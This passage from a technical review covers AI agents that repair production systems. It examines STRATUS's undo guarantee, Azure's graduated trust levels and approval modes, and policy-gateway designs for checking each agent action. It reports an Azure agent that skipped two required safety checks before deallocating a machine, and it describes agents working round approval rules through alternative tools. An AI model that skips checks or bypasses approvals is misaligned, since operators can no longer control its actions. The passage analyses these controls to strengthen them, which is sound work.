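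STRATUS cannot faithfully undo a command that deletes data. Suppose the mitigation agent clears a table of stuck payments to shorten a queue, and severity rises. Restoring the Kubernetes description brings back the programs but not the rows. STRATUS tries to refuse such commands, but its list of rules may miss some, as the paper acknowledges. In the published run, the agent passes a configuration to Kubernetes through standard input, a form of command that the list appears to block. A backup doesn't fully solve the problem, because restoring it erases any payments made since it was taken.

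Other effects leave the company. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that, where possible, holds back an agent's effects until it is safe to commit them. Once an effect has reached the outside world, the software can only compensate for it, as a refund compensates for a charge. An executive at Rubrik, which sells a rewind feature for agents, likewise conceded in IT Brew's *how reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026) that bank transfers are hard to reverse. Restoring an old state can also cause new harm. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), a naive restore can repeat an effect or revive a permission that should have lapsed. For example, if an undo marks a completed payment as pending, the customer may pay twice.

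Some state is in neither the data nor the description. For example, restoring an older configuration would not have freed the occupied ports at Bluesky. In the example above, the extra retries would probably leave a backlog even after the setting returned to three. If a repair takes down everything, including Kubernetes, the undo agent cannot perform the undo that the rule requires.

The limit on commands does little to limit risk, since one command can restart a single server or all of them. A command can also hang, and then the transaction never ends and STRATUS neither keeps nor reverses it. Chen and colleagues report that 10.5% of the commands from STRATUS with GPT-4o would have hung without the filters, so the filters protect against hanging more than the command limit does. A time limit on each repair and a cap on the number of servers it may affect would address the risk more directly.

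### Harm that the guarantee allows

Customers can suffer during a repair even when every assumption holds. Chen and colleagues call the severities inside a transaction hidden, but they are hidden only from the other agents, and customers in the example experience a severity of 31. The rule sets no ceiling on that peak, and STRATUS can retry nine times, so a single incident could include ten such episodes. In one of its two test suites, STRATUS failed on four problems after an average of 26 minutes on each. If real customers had been affected, even a perfect undo would have returned them to the original problem after that delay.

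Severity also leaves out harms such as corrupted records, leaked data and money spent. An agent could clear the alerts from a database permissions fault by giving every service full access, and the rule would keep that repair. Because severity is a weighted sum, a reduction in one kind of harm can also offset an increase in another. With the weights in the example, a change that clears six alerts but breaks one more commitment to customers lowers severity by one.

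The result also depends on when STRATUS measures. If it measures just after restarting the payment servers, severity has fallen, so STRATUS keeps the repair even though the relief is temporary. Measuring too soon can also lead it to undo a correct repair. In the published run, several programs were still crashing when the mitigation agent finished a correct repair. STRATUS waited five minutes before its final check, and by then every request succeeded. Had it checked after 15 seconds, as it did earlier in the same run, it would probably have undone the repair.

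### What the tests measured

The researchers tested STRATUS on two suites of practice systems with injected faults, AIOpsLab (13 mitigation problems) and ITBench (18). They compared STRATUS with the agent supplied with each suite and, on AIOpsLab, with two other agents, ReAct and Flash. Costs are averages per problem.

| Agent | Model | AIOpsLab solved | AIOpsLab cost | ITBench solved | ITBench cost |
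|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | GPT-4o | 69.2% | $0.88 | 50.0% | $6.11 |
| STRATUS | GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | $0.04 | 19.4% | $9.38 |
| STRATUS | Llama 3.3 | 23.1% | $0.36 | 28.0% | $0.76 |
| Suite's own agent | GPT-4o | 46.2% | $0.21 | 9.2% | not given |
| Suite's own agent | GPT-4o-mini | 7.7% | $0.003 | not given | not given |
| Suite's own agent | Llama 3.3 | 15.4% | $0.04 | 5.7% | not given |
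| Flash | GPT-4o | 38.5% | $0.15 | not tested | not tested |
| ReAct | GPT-4o | 23.1% | $0.11 | not tested | not tested |

According to the abstract, STRATUS succeeds at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents. The table supports this, but the lowest ratios come from very few solved problems (nine against six with GPT-4o on AIOpsLab, and three against two with Llama), and chance could easily produce gaps that small. The result also depends on the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. The headline figure comes from a temperature of zero. At four higher settings, STRATUS solved between 33% and 56% of the same problems, and at one of them it only matched AIOpsLab's own agent, at 46.2%. The gap is much wider on ITBench, but the reason has little to do with undo.

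Chen and colleagues also tested STRATUS with parts removed. On AIOpsLab with GPT-4o, the full system solved nine problems, a version that could retry but not undo solved three, and a version with a single attempt solved two. Every rival agent solved more than two with the same model, so STRATUS wasn't better at finding a repair the first time. It did better overall because it checked whether a repair had worked, undid the changes if it hadn't, and tried again, at about four times the cost of the next best agent. The rivals had no retries, and giving them some would have made the comparison fairer. The version without undo took longer and cost slightly more than the full system, so a smaller budget doesn't explain its poor result.

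The published run suggests why undoing a failed attempt matters. Someone had redeployed a hotel-booking service without its storage classes, the definitions that tell Kubernetes how to provide disk space. The agent created one that relied on Amazon's storage, which the practice system didn't have. Kubernetes doesn't allow changes to a storage class's provider after creation, so the wrong definition would have blocked a later correction under the same name. STRATUS deleted it, and on the second attempt the agent created all six missing definitions with the right kind of storage. The agent also restarted a healthy service because of a mistaken diagnosis, and STRATUS did not undo that change.

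STRATUS undid the first attempt there because its health checks still failed, and the log contains no severity score. It would probably have kept the useless definition under the formal rule, since creating it made nothing measurably worse. The tests therefore show the value of a stricter policy, which reverses every repair that fails to solve the problem, but not how often undo restored the earlier state exactly or how high severity rose during repairs. *Always-On Agents* finds the same gap across research on long-running agents, which often describes rollback but almost never measures it.

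STRATUS solved nine of the 18 ITBench problems whether or not it could undo its changes. When allowed only one attempt, it solved two. In eight of the problems, restarting the failing programs was enough because the injected fault didn't survive a restart. STRATUS discovered this and restarted them one by one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting might not fix a real fault, such as a bad configuration.

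Using GPT-4o, STRATUS got 29 of 32 AIOpsLab detection problems right. Its errors were on the three tests in which nothing was broken, so a program that always reported a fault would have got the same score. An agent with permission to make repairs would therefore sometimes start work on a healthy service, where b is close to zero and the promise not to make things worse matters most.

More recently, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), several of whom also co-wrote STRATUS, tested it on *SREGym*, a suite of 90 problems. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, STRATUS repaired 78.5% of failures, the highest rate of any agent they tested, which they attribute to undo and retry. Claude Code, a general coding agent without STRATUS's undo mechanism, reached 75.6% on the same model. When the researchers added unrelated minor disturbances, STRATUS fell to 61.1% while Claude Code stayed at 76.3%. STRATUS often ran out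 of its 30 minutes in those runs. It averaged only 1.6 attempts after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 3.8 in the runs without added disturbances, so it had less chance to benefit from undo. Clark and colleagues didn't test STRATUS with undo switched off, and the large gain GPT-4o got from undo may not carry over to a model that makes fewer bad repairs.

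## Azure Networking: permission to act that grows with a record of success

Microsoft's Azure Networking group gives its agents little authority at first and extends it, one category of incident at a time, as their repairs succeed. STRATUS's authority, by contrast, does not grow with experience. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes the Azure system, which repairs routers, switches and other devices on a live network with millions of customers. The paper is an insider's account, since Malik, its only author, works in the group.

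### Four agents and the messages between them

Suppose two routers share the traffic to a data centre and one starts to drop packets. The intake agent classifies the alert, sets its priority, and adds the router's history and its place in the network. It also decides whether the system may handle this kind of incident alone. The planning agent uses this information to pick a likely cause and a remedy, then writes a plan with conditions for success and for stopping. The plan might be to move all traffic to the healthy router, restart the faulty one, and then split the traffic between them again. The execution agent locks the faulty router, records its state and runs the plan step by step, keeping a log that makes a rollback possible. The verification agent then compares the router's state with the plan's predicted result and checks for a set period whether the fault returns.

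The plans draw on playbooks that the system builds from records of how engineers resolve incidents. It looks for recurring steps, writes them up with preconditions and checks, and tests each playbook against past incidents. To act on a device, an agent calls a "skill", a packaged tool modelled on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Each skill declares its inputs and the permissions it needs.

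Messages about one incident arrive in order, and the receiver has to acknowledge each one. Malik guarantees delivery at least once, so a message can arrive twice if an acknowledgement goes missing. Each skill therefore also declares whether running it twice has the same effect as running it once. Setting a route is safe to repeat, but a second restart would interrupt a router that had just recovered. Agents save their state at key decision points so that they can resume after a brief failure, but an agent that fails after restarting a router and before saving could restart it again when it resumes.

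If an agent doesn't respond within its time limit, the orchestrator passes the incident to a person. Malik doesn't explain what stops a slow execution agent from finishing its repair after an engineer has taken over. One way to prevent this would be to let the engineer revoke the agent's lock on the router.

### Blast radius and rollback

Before a repair, the system estimates the blast radius. It uses a map of the network to identify which services and customers would suffer if the repair went wrong. It also confirms that the remaining devices can carry the load and checks for other work in progress that could add to the harm. If the result exceeds a configured limit, the system blocks the repair and escalates.

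Malik gives no formula, but the router pair shows how the checks would work. Suppose each router can carry 100 units of traffic and now carries 40. With the first out of service, the second would carry 80, so the repair can go ahead. At 60 units each, the second would have to carry 120, so the redundancy check would fail. The checks should also block the repair at 40 units each if another team is about to upgrade the second router.

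The estimate depends on the map. If the map omits a power supply that both routers share, the check overestimates the network's redundancy. Malik reports that no autonomous action exceeded its predicted blast radius, but this is reassuring only if the predictions weren't too generous. Separate caps limit how often agents may act and how many devices they may affect at once, which limits the damage even when the map is wrong.

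If the verification agent's checks fail or health measurements worsen beyond a threshold, the system restores a saved device configuration or the earlier traffic routing without human approval. This rollback rule is stricter than STRATUS's formal rule, which keeps a useless repair as long as it does no measurable harm. Malik also requires every action to be reversible, yet the permission scheme includes a class of "destructive" actions. Even a restart isn't fully reversible, because rollback can't recover the connections the restart cut.

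### When a person takes over

| Trigger | What sets it off | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | An agent misses its time limit | The orchestrator itself has stopped |
| Low confidence | An agent's confidence in its diagnosis or plan falls below a threshold | The agent is confident and wrong |
| Unfamiliar incident | Statistical tests find that the incident differs from known patterns | A new fault produces familiar symptoms |
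| Large blast radius | The estimate exceeds the limit | The network map is out of date |

Malik doesn't discuss the weaknesses in the last column, which follow from the design. The third trigger is also unclear. In a novel situation, the planning agent may search for a skill whose description seems to fit, and Malik doesn't specify when it should search and when it should give up. After an escalation, the engineer still gets the system's diagnostic findings and suggested actions.

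An agent's plan must pass fixed safety checks, however confident the agent is. For critical decisions, several separate runs of a model must also agree, which catches random errors better than errors that the runs share.

### Gaining and losing authority

Malik defines five trust levels.

| Level | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, advisory | Suggests an action | Carry it out |
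| 1, supervised | Acts after approval | Approve each action |
| 2, monitored | Acts alone | Review the repair afterwards |
| 3, autonomous | Acts alone in approved categories | Take no part in individual repairs |
| 4, self-improving | Also revises its own procedures in light of results | Not specified |

Promotion depends on five measures: the share of incidents resolved correctly without human help, the average time to a verified resolution, the share of actions that were unnecessary or wrong, the frequency of rollbacks, and how often people override the agent. All five must stay beyond their thresholds for a minimum period. Malik doesn't give the thresholds or the period.

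Two of these measures mean different things at different levels. At levels 0 and 1 a person takes part in every incident, so the first measure, taken literally, would always be zero. The group presumably uses a substitute, such as how often engineers accept a suggestion unchanged. At level 3 nobody reviews individual repairs, so overrides become rare whether or not the repairs are good.

Circuit breakers demote the agent when it fails too often. If the failure rate in one category of incident passes a threshold within a time window, the agent drops to a lower level for that category only, so a run of failed router restarts would not reduce its authority over faulty cables. If failures spike across all categories, the whole system can fall back to only giving advice. Frequent overrides lead to a review and possibly a demotion.

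A breaker trips only after several repairs have failed. The global breaker also hands every incident back to the on-call engineers at once, probably during a crisis, and they may be out of practice by then.

Google has a control that acts earlier. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe software that scores the risk of each proposed change and asks a person to approve it if the risk is high or production looks abnormal, even when the agent normally acts alone. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that can pause all agent actions or revoke agents' authority to act alone everywhere. Google's agents gain authority by matching repairs that human experts have verified, down to the exact program and version, so Google can measure an agent's success before giving it any permission to act.

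### How much a clean record proves

If an agent's true failure rate is ε, the chance of N independent repairs without a failure is (1 − ε)^N. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, after N repairs without a failure. The paper *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the formula to a rule that grants autonomy after ten clean approvals, when the failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%.

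By the same formula, ruling out a failure rate above 5% takes 59 clean repairs, and above 1% takes 299. Azure Networking can collect those quickly for common faults, but a category with one incident a week would take more than a year to reach 59 and almost six years to reach 299. Network incidents also often aren't independent, so fifty successful restarts during one week of the same firmware bug are closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty.

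A record of success also applies only to the system that produced it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a change of model, prompt or surrounding software reopens the question of whether the system should be allowed to act. Malik has no rule for such changes, and at level 4 the agent changes its own procedures, so some of its past successes come from procedures it no longer uses.

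In *From Reactive to Autonomous*, a companion paper from August, Malik (2026) complains that organisations fixate on the worst possible AI failure instead of the expected outcome. The complaint is fair for frequent, minor faults. But when a repair could disconnect a data centre, the worst case may account for most of the expected harm, and a few hundred clean repairs provide almost no evidence about a one-in-ten-thousand failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* concludes that a local record, however clean, can't justify wider autonomy for such actions. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* likewise sets no number of successes that would exempt its most severe classes of action from review.

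### What the deployment achieved

Malik reports that, for well-understood failures, the agents resolved over 90% of incidents without human help and cut resolution time from hours to minutes. They made unnecessary repairs in under 5% of cases, and none of those repairs visibly affected customers. The June paper doesn't give the number of incidents or repairs, and it describes the period only as "multiple months".

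The August paper gives some of the missing details. At the start, the network had over 12 million devices and about 3,000 incidents a day. Over roughly 18 months, the group standardised its rules, introduced AI recommendations and then let the agents act. While the AI only made recommendations, 94% of them were accurate, but the organisation still wanted extensive demonstrations before it let the agents act alone. The number of categories the agents handled alone then grew from 12 to 47 in six months. They resolved 96.6% of "qualified" incidents, and average resolution time fell from 10.2 hours to five minutes.

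Malik doesn't report how many of the 3,000 daily incidents qualified. The intake agent helps decide which ones do, so a cautious agent would raise the success rate by passing hard cases to people. Selection may also inflate the gain in speed. The 10.2-hour figure covers common categories before the change, while the five-minute figure covers only incidents the agents resolved themselves, which were probably easier. An ordinary script might also have resolved some of those in minutes.

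A controlled comparison would separate these effects, for example by randomly assigning eligible incidents to the agents or to engineers using the existing scripts. Google ran A/B tests of a tool that only suggests a likely cause, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that it cut the time to mitigate by 10%. That tool has far less authority than Malik's agents, so the figures aren't comparable, but the tests show that a large operator can run such an experiment. Zhao and colleagues count a deployment as evidence that people use a system, but require a controlled comparison to show that it improves outcomes.

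The missing counts matter most for the unnecessary repairs. The table assumes a 4.9% rate and three illustrative volumes, the largest of which is every incident on the network.

| Incidents the agents handle per day | Unnecessary repairs per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 5 | about 1,800 |
| 1,000 | 49 | about 17,900 |
| 3,000 | 147 | about 53,700 |

An unnecessary repair doesn't always affect customers. If the agents restart a healthy router while its partner has capacity to spare, customers notice nothing, though the network has less protection against a second fault for a few minutes. A record with no visible harm is stronger evidence of safety when it covers more unnecessary repairs. After only 20, the formula above would give an upper bound of one in seven on the chance that the next one does visible harm. After six months at 49 a day, the bound would be about one in 2,900.

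The August claim about harm is also narrower. Malik writes that autonomous actions caused no incidents of severity 1 or 2, the two most serious grades, which does not rule out minor ones.

### Approvals in the commercial Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent, which Microsoft sells to its cloud customers, has two run modes instead of five trust levels. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, an agent in Review mode investigates on its own, proposes a change to the customer's Azure systems and waits for an administrator to approve it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports afterwards. Customers choose a mode for each incident response plan, much as Malik's system sets a trust level for each category.

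Promotion is manual, and the run-modes page describes no automatic demotion. Microsoft advises customers to start with Review, watch the recommendations for two to four weeks, and switch the cases they always approve to Autonomous. An alert that fires once a day would produce at most 28 approvals in that time, and even 28 cases without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 10%. An approval also doesn't prove that anyone evaluated the recommendation. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* cites an acknowledgment in the roadmap of OpenClaw, another agent, that users switch to unattended operation when prompts arrive faster than they can read them.

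A new agent starts in Review mode, but a new incident response plan starts in Autonomous, even though Microsoft's *Run modes* page recommends Review for production incidents. In an older version of the page, plans also started in Review, and no plan could have more autonomy than the agent-wide setting allowed. That setting now applies only to plans with no mode of their own.

Permissions provide a second barrier. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* explains that an agent can only read until someone grants it write access, and suggests starting with a single resource. In either mode, the agent will not run delete commands or touch Key Vault, where Azure customers store passwords and keys.

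Review mode doesn't cover emails, chat messages or queries to outside data sources. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* describes extra rules that allow a tool, deny it or require the agent to ask first, but Autonomous mode approves the "ask" cases automatically. Any user can also allow a tool for one conversation. The tool then runs without an administrator's approval even in Review mode, unless a global rule denies it.

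Microsoft's example of a repair shows how a record of success can mislead. Memory use on a server climbs for two hours and reaches 94%. The agent recommends a restart because one resolved a similar problem in January. After approval and the restart, memory use falls to 42% and the agent declares the incident resolved. If the program has a leak, like the payment service with its unlimited cache, memory use will climb again. The record would then show two successful restarts, even though nobody had fixed the leak. Malik's period of watching for a relapse would help only if it lasted longer than the leak takes to fill the memory.

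Past success also contributed to a real mistake. Microsoft describes an agent that had to pass five safety checks before deallocating a virtual machine, which means shutting it down and releasing its hardware. The logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent found a similar case in its memory in which deallocation had been safe, and went ahead without the other two checks. The product team now describes a stricter rule than the run modes require, under which every change in production waits for human approval. It is also building a guard, outside the agent's control, that scores each action by what it does, what it affects and whether the evidence is current. Under that design, a person should have made the decision because two checks were missing, however many earlier deallocations had gone well.

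## Policy gateways: checking each action before it runs

The guard that Microsoft is building would check each action separately, regardless of the agent's track record. Two proposals describe how such a policy gateway could work. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes one for large companies whose agents read documents, send messages and change business records. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) describes one that two to four engineers could set up to look after data pipelines, the scheduled jobs that move and transform a company's data.

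Neither paper reports a live deployment. Tallam built only the decision-making core and ran it on synthetic workflows. The core applied the permission rules correctly in every trial and took a few millionths of a second per decision. This is good evidence that the code follows its own rules, but it doesn't show that the rules would stop a real agent from doing harm. Eshun and colleagues call their design prescriptive rather than empirical. Their proof of concept is a single Python file that runs the whole loop from alert to repair. Bilal and colleagues found a similar gap when they examined 13 operational systems built on language models. None had tests that covered a proposal, an independent check, the execution and a full rollback as one chain.

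### One decision, enforced in four places

Ordinary authorisation software checks whether a user may perform an action, returns yes or no, and keeps no memory of the request. An agent could therefore take half of the payment servers out of service to inspect them, then restart the other half. Each step might be permissible alone, but together they shut down payments. Tallam's own example is an agent that reads a confidential document and then writes to someone outside the company, each of which it is allowed to do.

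Tallam therefore separates deciding from enforcing. A "reasoning plane" makes every decision, based on the agent's plan, the chain of people and agents that gave the agent authority, and the session so far. Despite its name, it is rule-based software that always gives the same answer to the same inputs. Four other planes enforce the decision with equipment most companies already own. For the payment rollback, the network plane would let the request reach the deployment system, and the identity plane would issue a short-lived credential for the payment service alone. The endpoint plane would confirm that the machine running the agent is in an approved state, and the data plane would limit the records the agent can read.

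If one of these planes can't do its part, the action doesn't run, which engineers call failing closed. A policy may make an exception for speed by letting a slow plane finish its work after the action has started, and reversing the action if that plane then fails. Such actions are protected only to the extent that they can be undone.

The reasoning plane can intervene at seven points: when the agent forms a plan, retrieves information, picks a tool, fills in the tool's arguments, sends the action, and receives the result, and when the system seals the record. The check on the plan comes earliest and covers the most, but few agent frameworks have a place to attach it. Most existing checks happen as the agent sends the action. At that point the gateway has little information about the agent's purpose, but it can still stop the action without undoing anything.

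At each point, the reasoning plane can let the agent continue unchanged or give one of six responses.

| Response | What happens | Example in the payment incident |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent stops until a condition holds | The gateway rechecks the agent's permissions |
| Escalate | The agent stops until a higher authority decides | The payments engineer rules on the rollback |
| Narrow | The agent continues with fewer permissions | It keeps access to payments and loses access to checkout |
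| Modify | The gateway rewrites the request | A rollback of 20 servers becomes a rollback of one |
| Defer | The action waits for an event, up to a deadline | The rollback waits for a database backup to finish |
| Rollback | The system returns to a checkpoint and compensates for completed actions | The newer release comes back because the older one made errors worse |

A plain refusal is equivalent to a pause that never ends. A pause with a time limit, as Tallam defines it, ends with the agent resuming, whereas a deferred action that reaches its deadline goes back for a new decision. At the last check before an action runs, resuming would let the action go ahead unresolved. An operator who wants the gateway to fail closed should therefore treat an expired pause as a refusal.

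### What happens during an approval hold

When the gateway escalates, it saves the current state of the agent's run. If the agent was about to send an action, the saved state includes the exact request, a checkpoint to return to, and a token that identifies the request so that it doesn't run twice. The gateway then registers a pending approval with a named authority and notifies that authority, which can be a person, an agent with more permissions, or an outside workflow. The original agent stays suspended until the answer arrives.

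The engineer can answer with any of the six responses, such as narrowing the rollback to one data centre. The gateway applies the answer to the saved state, and the agent continues from there instead of restarting its investigation. Tallam sets no time limit on escalation, so a request that nobody answers at three in the morning would wait while customers' payments fail. A working system would need a deadline after which the request goes to a second engineer, and it should never treat a missing answer as approval.

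Approval rules often name a particular action, so an agent can get the same result through a different action that doesn't need approval. In Tallam's example, a company requires approval for emails to outsiders, but the agent adds an outsider to a meeting and sends the information in the calendar invitation. Tallam instead requires approval for a capability, "send information outside the company", which both the email and calendar tools need. An operations team could do the same for rollbacks. Sending all traffic to the few servers that still run the old payment release has the same effect as a rollback, so the traffic and rollback tools should both require the capability "change which payment release customers use".

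### Risk tiers, chat approvals and code review

The design by Eshun and colleagues has seven layers: the pipelines themselves, telemetry, incident memory, reasoning, approval, execution and verification. Fixed rules handle failures the team already understands, without a language model. Only unclear cases go to four agents, which handle triage, diagnosis, planning and verification. The planning agent may choose only from a library of approved actions. If none fits, it must hand its findings to an engineer.

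Each action in the library has a risk tier. The examples below come from a sample policy in the paper.

| Tier | Example | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Run a failed task again | Automatic, up to five times a day for each pipeline |
| Medium | Reprocess a section of data | One engineer approves in chat, and the agent's confidence in its diagnosis is at least 0.8 |
| Medium | Roll back a deployment | An engineer approves the change through code review |
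| High | Change the structure of a database | The agent only recommends, and a person makes the change through code review |

The paper's text is stricter than its sample policy, because it lists production deployments among the high-risk actions that always need a person. A rollback is also a deployment, though it returns to a version that has already run in production. A team should decide before an incident which tier applies to rollbacks. Unlike the gate Bilal and colleagues proposed, the sample policy uses the model's confidence, but high confidence can't replace the engineer's approval.

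Engineers approve operational actions through a bot in Slack or Microsoft Teams, where they already work. Changes to code or configuration go through a pull request, a proposed edit that a colleague reviews before it joins the shared code. A rollback becomes a "git revert", a new edit that cancels the earlier one, followed by another deployment. The reviewer sees which lines will change, and Git records the change. If the deployment system can switch straight back to the previous build, that would probably end an outage faster, because customers wouldn't have to wait for tests and redeployment.

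After approval, a separate workflow service runs the action, so the agent never gets a command line on the production system. The service accepts only actions on the approved list, limits how often they run and how much they can affect, and records who started and approved each one. The limits matter most when a wrong repair sets off new alerts, which could lead the agents to make more wrong repairs.

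The verification agent then watches the pipeline for a set period before it closes the incident. Eshun and colleagues label each stored success as automatically verified or confirmed by a person, since a pipeline sometimes recovers by coincidence. If the same diagnosis and repair keep recurring, the team can turn them into a fixed rule that handles later incidents of that kind without a language model.

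### Conditions for a safe repair

A risk tier describes an action in general, but the action's safety also depends on the state of the service. Bilal and colleagues propose four conditions that a repair should meet before it runs. In their notation, a is the action, s is the state of the service, and t + 1 is the moment after the action.

- **Latency:** Pr[L₉₉(sₜ₊₁) ≤ L_max] ≥ 1 − ε. L₉₉ is the time within which 99% of requests finish. With a limit of two seconds and ε = 0.05, the forecast must give at least a 95% chance of meeting the limit.
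- **Error budget:** B(t + 1) ≥ B_min. An error budget is the number of failures that a service's targets allow in a period. If 99.9% of ten million monthly payments must succeed, the budget is 10,000 failures, and some minimum has to remain unspent.
- **Blast radius:** |U(a)| ≤ β_max. U(a) is the set of users or components that the action affects, and its size must stay under a cap.
- **Dependencies:** Reachable(Gₜ₊₁, S_critical) = true. G is the map of which services depend on which, and the critical ones must still be reachable afterwards.

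These conditions make sense for a change to a healthy service but would block useful repairs during an outage. Suppose payments take nine seconds, and limiting checkout's retries would cut that to four. An on-call engineer would accept that improvement, but the action fails the latency condition because four seconds is still over the limit. The error budget condition is worse because once an incident has used up the budget, every action fails, including the correct one. A gateway for incidents would need relative conditions, such as a forecast that the service will do better with the repair than without it.

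Whether an action passes also depends on the forecast period. Restarting the payment servers passes the latency condition if the forecast covers ten minutes, but fails if the forecast extends until the cache refills. Bilal and colleagues present the conditions as templates and leave the choice of period, thresholds and forecasting method to whoever applies them.

For network changes, they add a risk score:

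Risk = α · Blast + β · Novelty + γ · (1 − Coverage)

Novelty measures how much a change differs from known safe ones, and coverage measures how thoroughly the tests check what the change affects. With all weights set to 1, a payment rollback might score 0.2 for blast radius, 0.1 for novelty and 0.1 for untested parts, a total of 0.4. A hurried patch that limits the cache might score 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7, a total of 1.6. With a threshold of 0.8, the gate would admit the rollback and block the patch. Even a change with a low risk score must comply with policy and pass every safety check.

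The network safety checks must hold throughout a change, whereas those in STRATUS must hold only at the end. If a payment team adopted the stricter rule and required a minimum number of working servers, restarting all 20 at once would fail the check, but restarting them one by one would pass.

### The payment rollback, step by step

The following policy combines elements of both designs. The details are illustrative.

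```
Roll back the payment service
  Who may ask:   the payment repair agent
  How far:       one version back
  Risk:          medium
  Approval:      one payments on-call engineer, valid for 10 minutes
  Execution:     one server first, then groups of five
  Limit:         twice a day

Delete payment records
  Blocked for every agent

Anything else
  Blocked; notify the on-call engineer
```

Version 42 of the payment service, which has the unlimited cache, is running on 20 servers. The payment repair agent requests a rollback to version 41.

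The gateway first verifies the agent's credential and the chain through which the agent got its authority. Under Tallam's rule, the agent has only the permissions shared by every account and agent in that chain. If the engineer's account may restart, roll back and delete, the orchestrator may restart and roll back, and the repair agent may only roll back, then the chain allows only a rollback. Neither agent can delete anything, even if one gets the other to try.

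Next, the gateway has to turn the target, "the payment release", into an exact service, environment and version, and confirm that version 41 still exists. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin et al., 2026) recommends that a request fail if its target is ambiguous, so that the agent can't guess. The gateway then looks up the risk class, which is medium, and finds that the action needs one approval.

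The gateway also takes its own readings of the service instead of relying on the agent's description. Nineteen servers are healthy, nobody else is deploying, and the forecast for version 41 is good. The gateway suspends the request and sends the payments engineer the proposed change, the reason for it and these readings.

The engineer approves six minutes later. Du and colleagues advise tying an approval to a specific target and change, and checking its conditions again just before the action runs. If a colleague released version 43 with a limit on the cache during those six minutes, going back to version 41 would remove that fix, so the approval should lapse.

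If nothing has changed, the workflow service moves one server to version 41, compares it with the others for five minutes, and then moves the rest in groups. If the deployment system doesn't respond to a command, the workflow service must check whether that system accepted it before resending it.

A command can complete while customers still can't pay, so the gateway waits until payments finish within two seconds and the retry queue has drained. It also keeps monitoring for longer than the cache took to fill. The log entry then records who requested the action and under whose authority, which rule applied, who approved it, what ran and how the service responded. Tallam's design digitally signs each record and links it to the others in a chain, so anyone who alters or removes a record leaves a detectable break.

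Now suppose the agent finds that memory growth began with version 40 and asks to roll back to version 39. The policy allows a rollback of only one version, because older versions may be unable to read current payment records. The gateway therefore blocks the request and notifies the engineer. The agent's diagnosis may well be correct, but the engineer can find out whether version 39 would still work with the database and then decide.

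### Removing tools in advance

A company can also limit an agent by not giving it certain tools. Du and colleagues work at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. One of their systems, APEXA, helps scientists analyse X-ray measurements. It has 60 tools and five specialist agents, for calibration, analysis, knowledge, motors and visualisation. A fixed router uses the keywords in each request to send it to one specialist, which sees only its own tools. The motor specialist therefore can't call the tools that overwrite files or start long analyses.

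With this method, the triage agent in the payment incident would have no rollback tool. Even if it were completely wrong about the cause, it couldn't change the release, and nobody would have to write a rule about when it may. But the method can't distinguish a good rollback from a bad one, because the repair agent needs the tool for both. It also relies on the router to select the right specialist.

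Hiding a tool from an agent may also leave the underlying system accessible. If the agent can write and run code on a machine that holds credentials for the deployment system, that code may be able to connect directly. Du and colleagues recommend placing a separate gateway in front of the instruments that allows only reading by default and opens specific controls for writing. Because the gateway sits outside the agent's software, no change to that software can lift the restriction.

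Dividing up tools doesn't work everywhere at the same facility. Its particle accelerator has a single control system with a few million channels, and every instrument depends on it, so there is no natural boundary between specialists. The engineers there use a platform called Osprey, which gives agents mostly read access and checks each write against a list of permitted channels and a limit for each channel. Similarly, an online service can give checkout and payments separate agents with separate tools, but a database that both use needs checks on each action.

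### What a gateway misses

A list of forbidden actions fails when an agent does something nobody foresaw. A list of permitted actions is safer because it blocks everything else, though it also blocks the right repair for a new kind of failure. Attaching rules to capabilities closes some gaps, but someone has to label every tool correctly. Tallam's calendar example works only if somebody realised beforehand that an invitation sends information outside the company.

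A permitted action can also be wrong in its context. If version 42 changed the format of payment records and the policy's author didn't know, even rolling back one version would break payments. Bilal and colleagues point out that even a correct gate guarantees only the properties that somebody modelled. A defect in the checker or a fault in the deployment system can still lead to harm. The trial on one server helps because it can reveal problems that no rule covers.

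Approvals take time. If 200 payments fail each minute, 1,200 fail during the engineer's six-minute approval. Tallam's figure of microseconds per decision doesn't include this wait. Eshun and colleagues leave measuring their design's effect on recovery time to future work, so that effect can't yet be compared with the harm that approvals prevent. To keep approval from becoming a formality, they suggest that people regularly audit a sample of the agent's diagnoses and automatic approvals.

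Logs, tickets and other telemetry may contain hostile instructions, so a system must treat them as data, never as commands. Bilal and colleagues would let an agent use untrusted text to form a hypothesis, but require independent evidence before any change. Tallam relies on blocking the actions that hostile text might cause, without trying to recognise the text itself. This protects against actions outside the agent's permissions, but is less effective when a false reading makes a permitted rollback look necessary, particularly if the gateway takes its readings from the same source.

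The gateway can fail, perhaps because the outage has also taken down the identity service it needs. A gateway that fails closed blocks the repair, and one that fails open lets every request through unchecked. Engineers therefore need an emergency route that doesn't depend on the gateway, with credentials that no agent can access. An attacker who controls the gateway could approve any action, and Tallam's threat model doesn't cover this case.

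A gateway also provides no protection against actions that bypass it, and two production failures discussed later involved access that bypassed review. At the Advanced Photon Source, one tool server carries out instrument commands as soon as it receives them. Du and colleagues deliberately left out an approval step because they want approvals handled in the agent's own software, where the operator can see them. Any program that connects to the server without adding that step can move the equipment without review.

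## Amazon's Kiro team: read-only triage with a human decision

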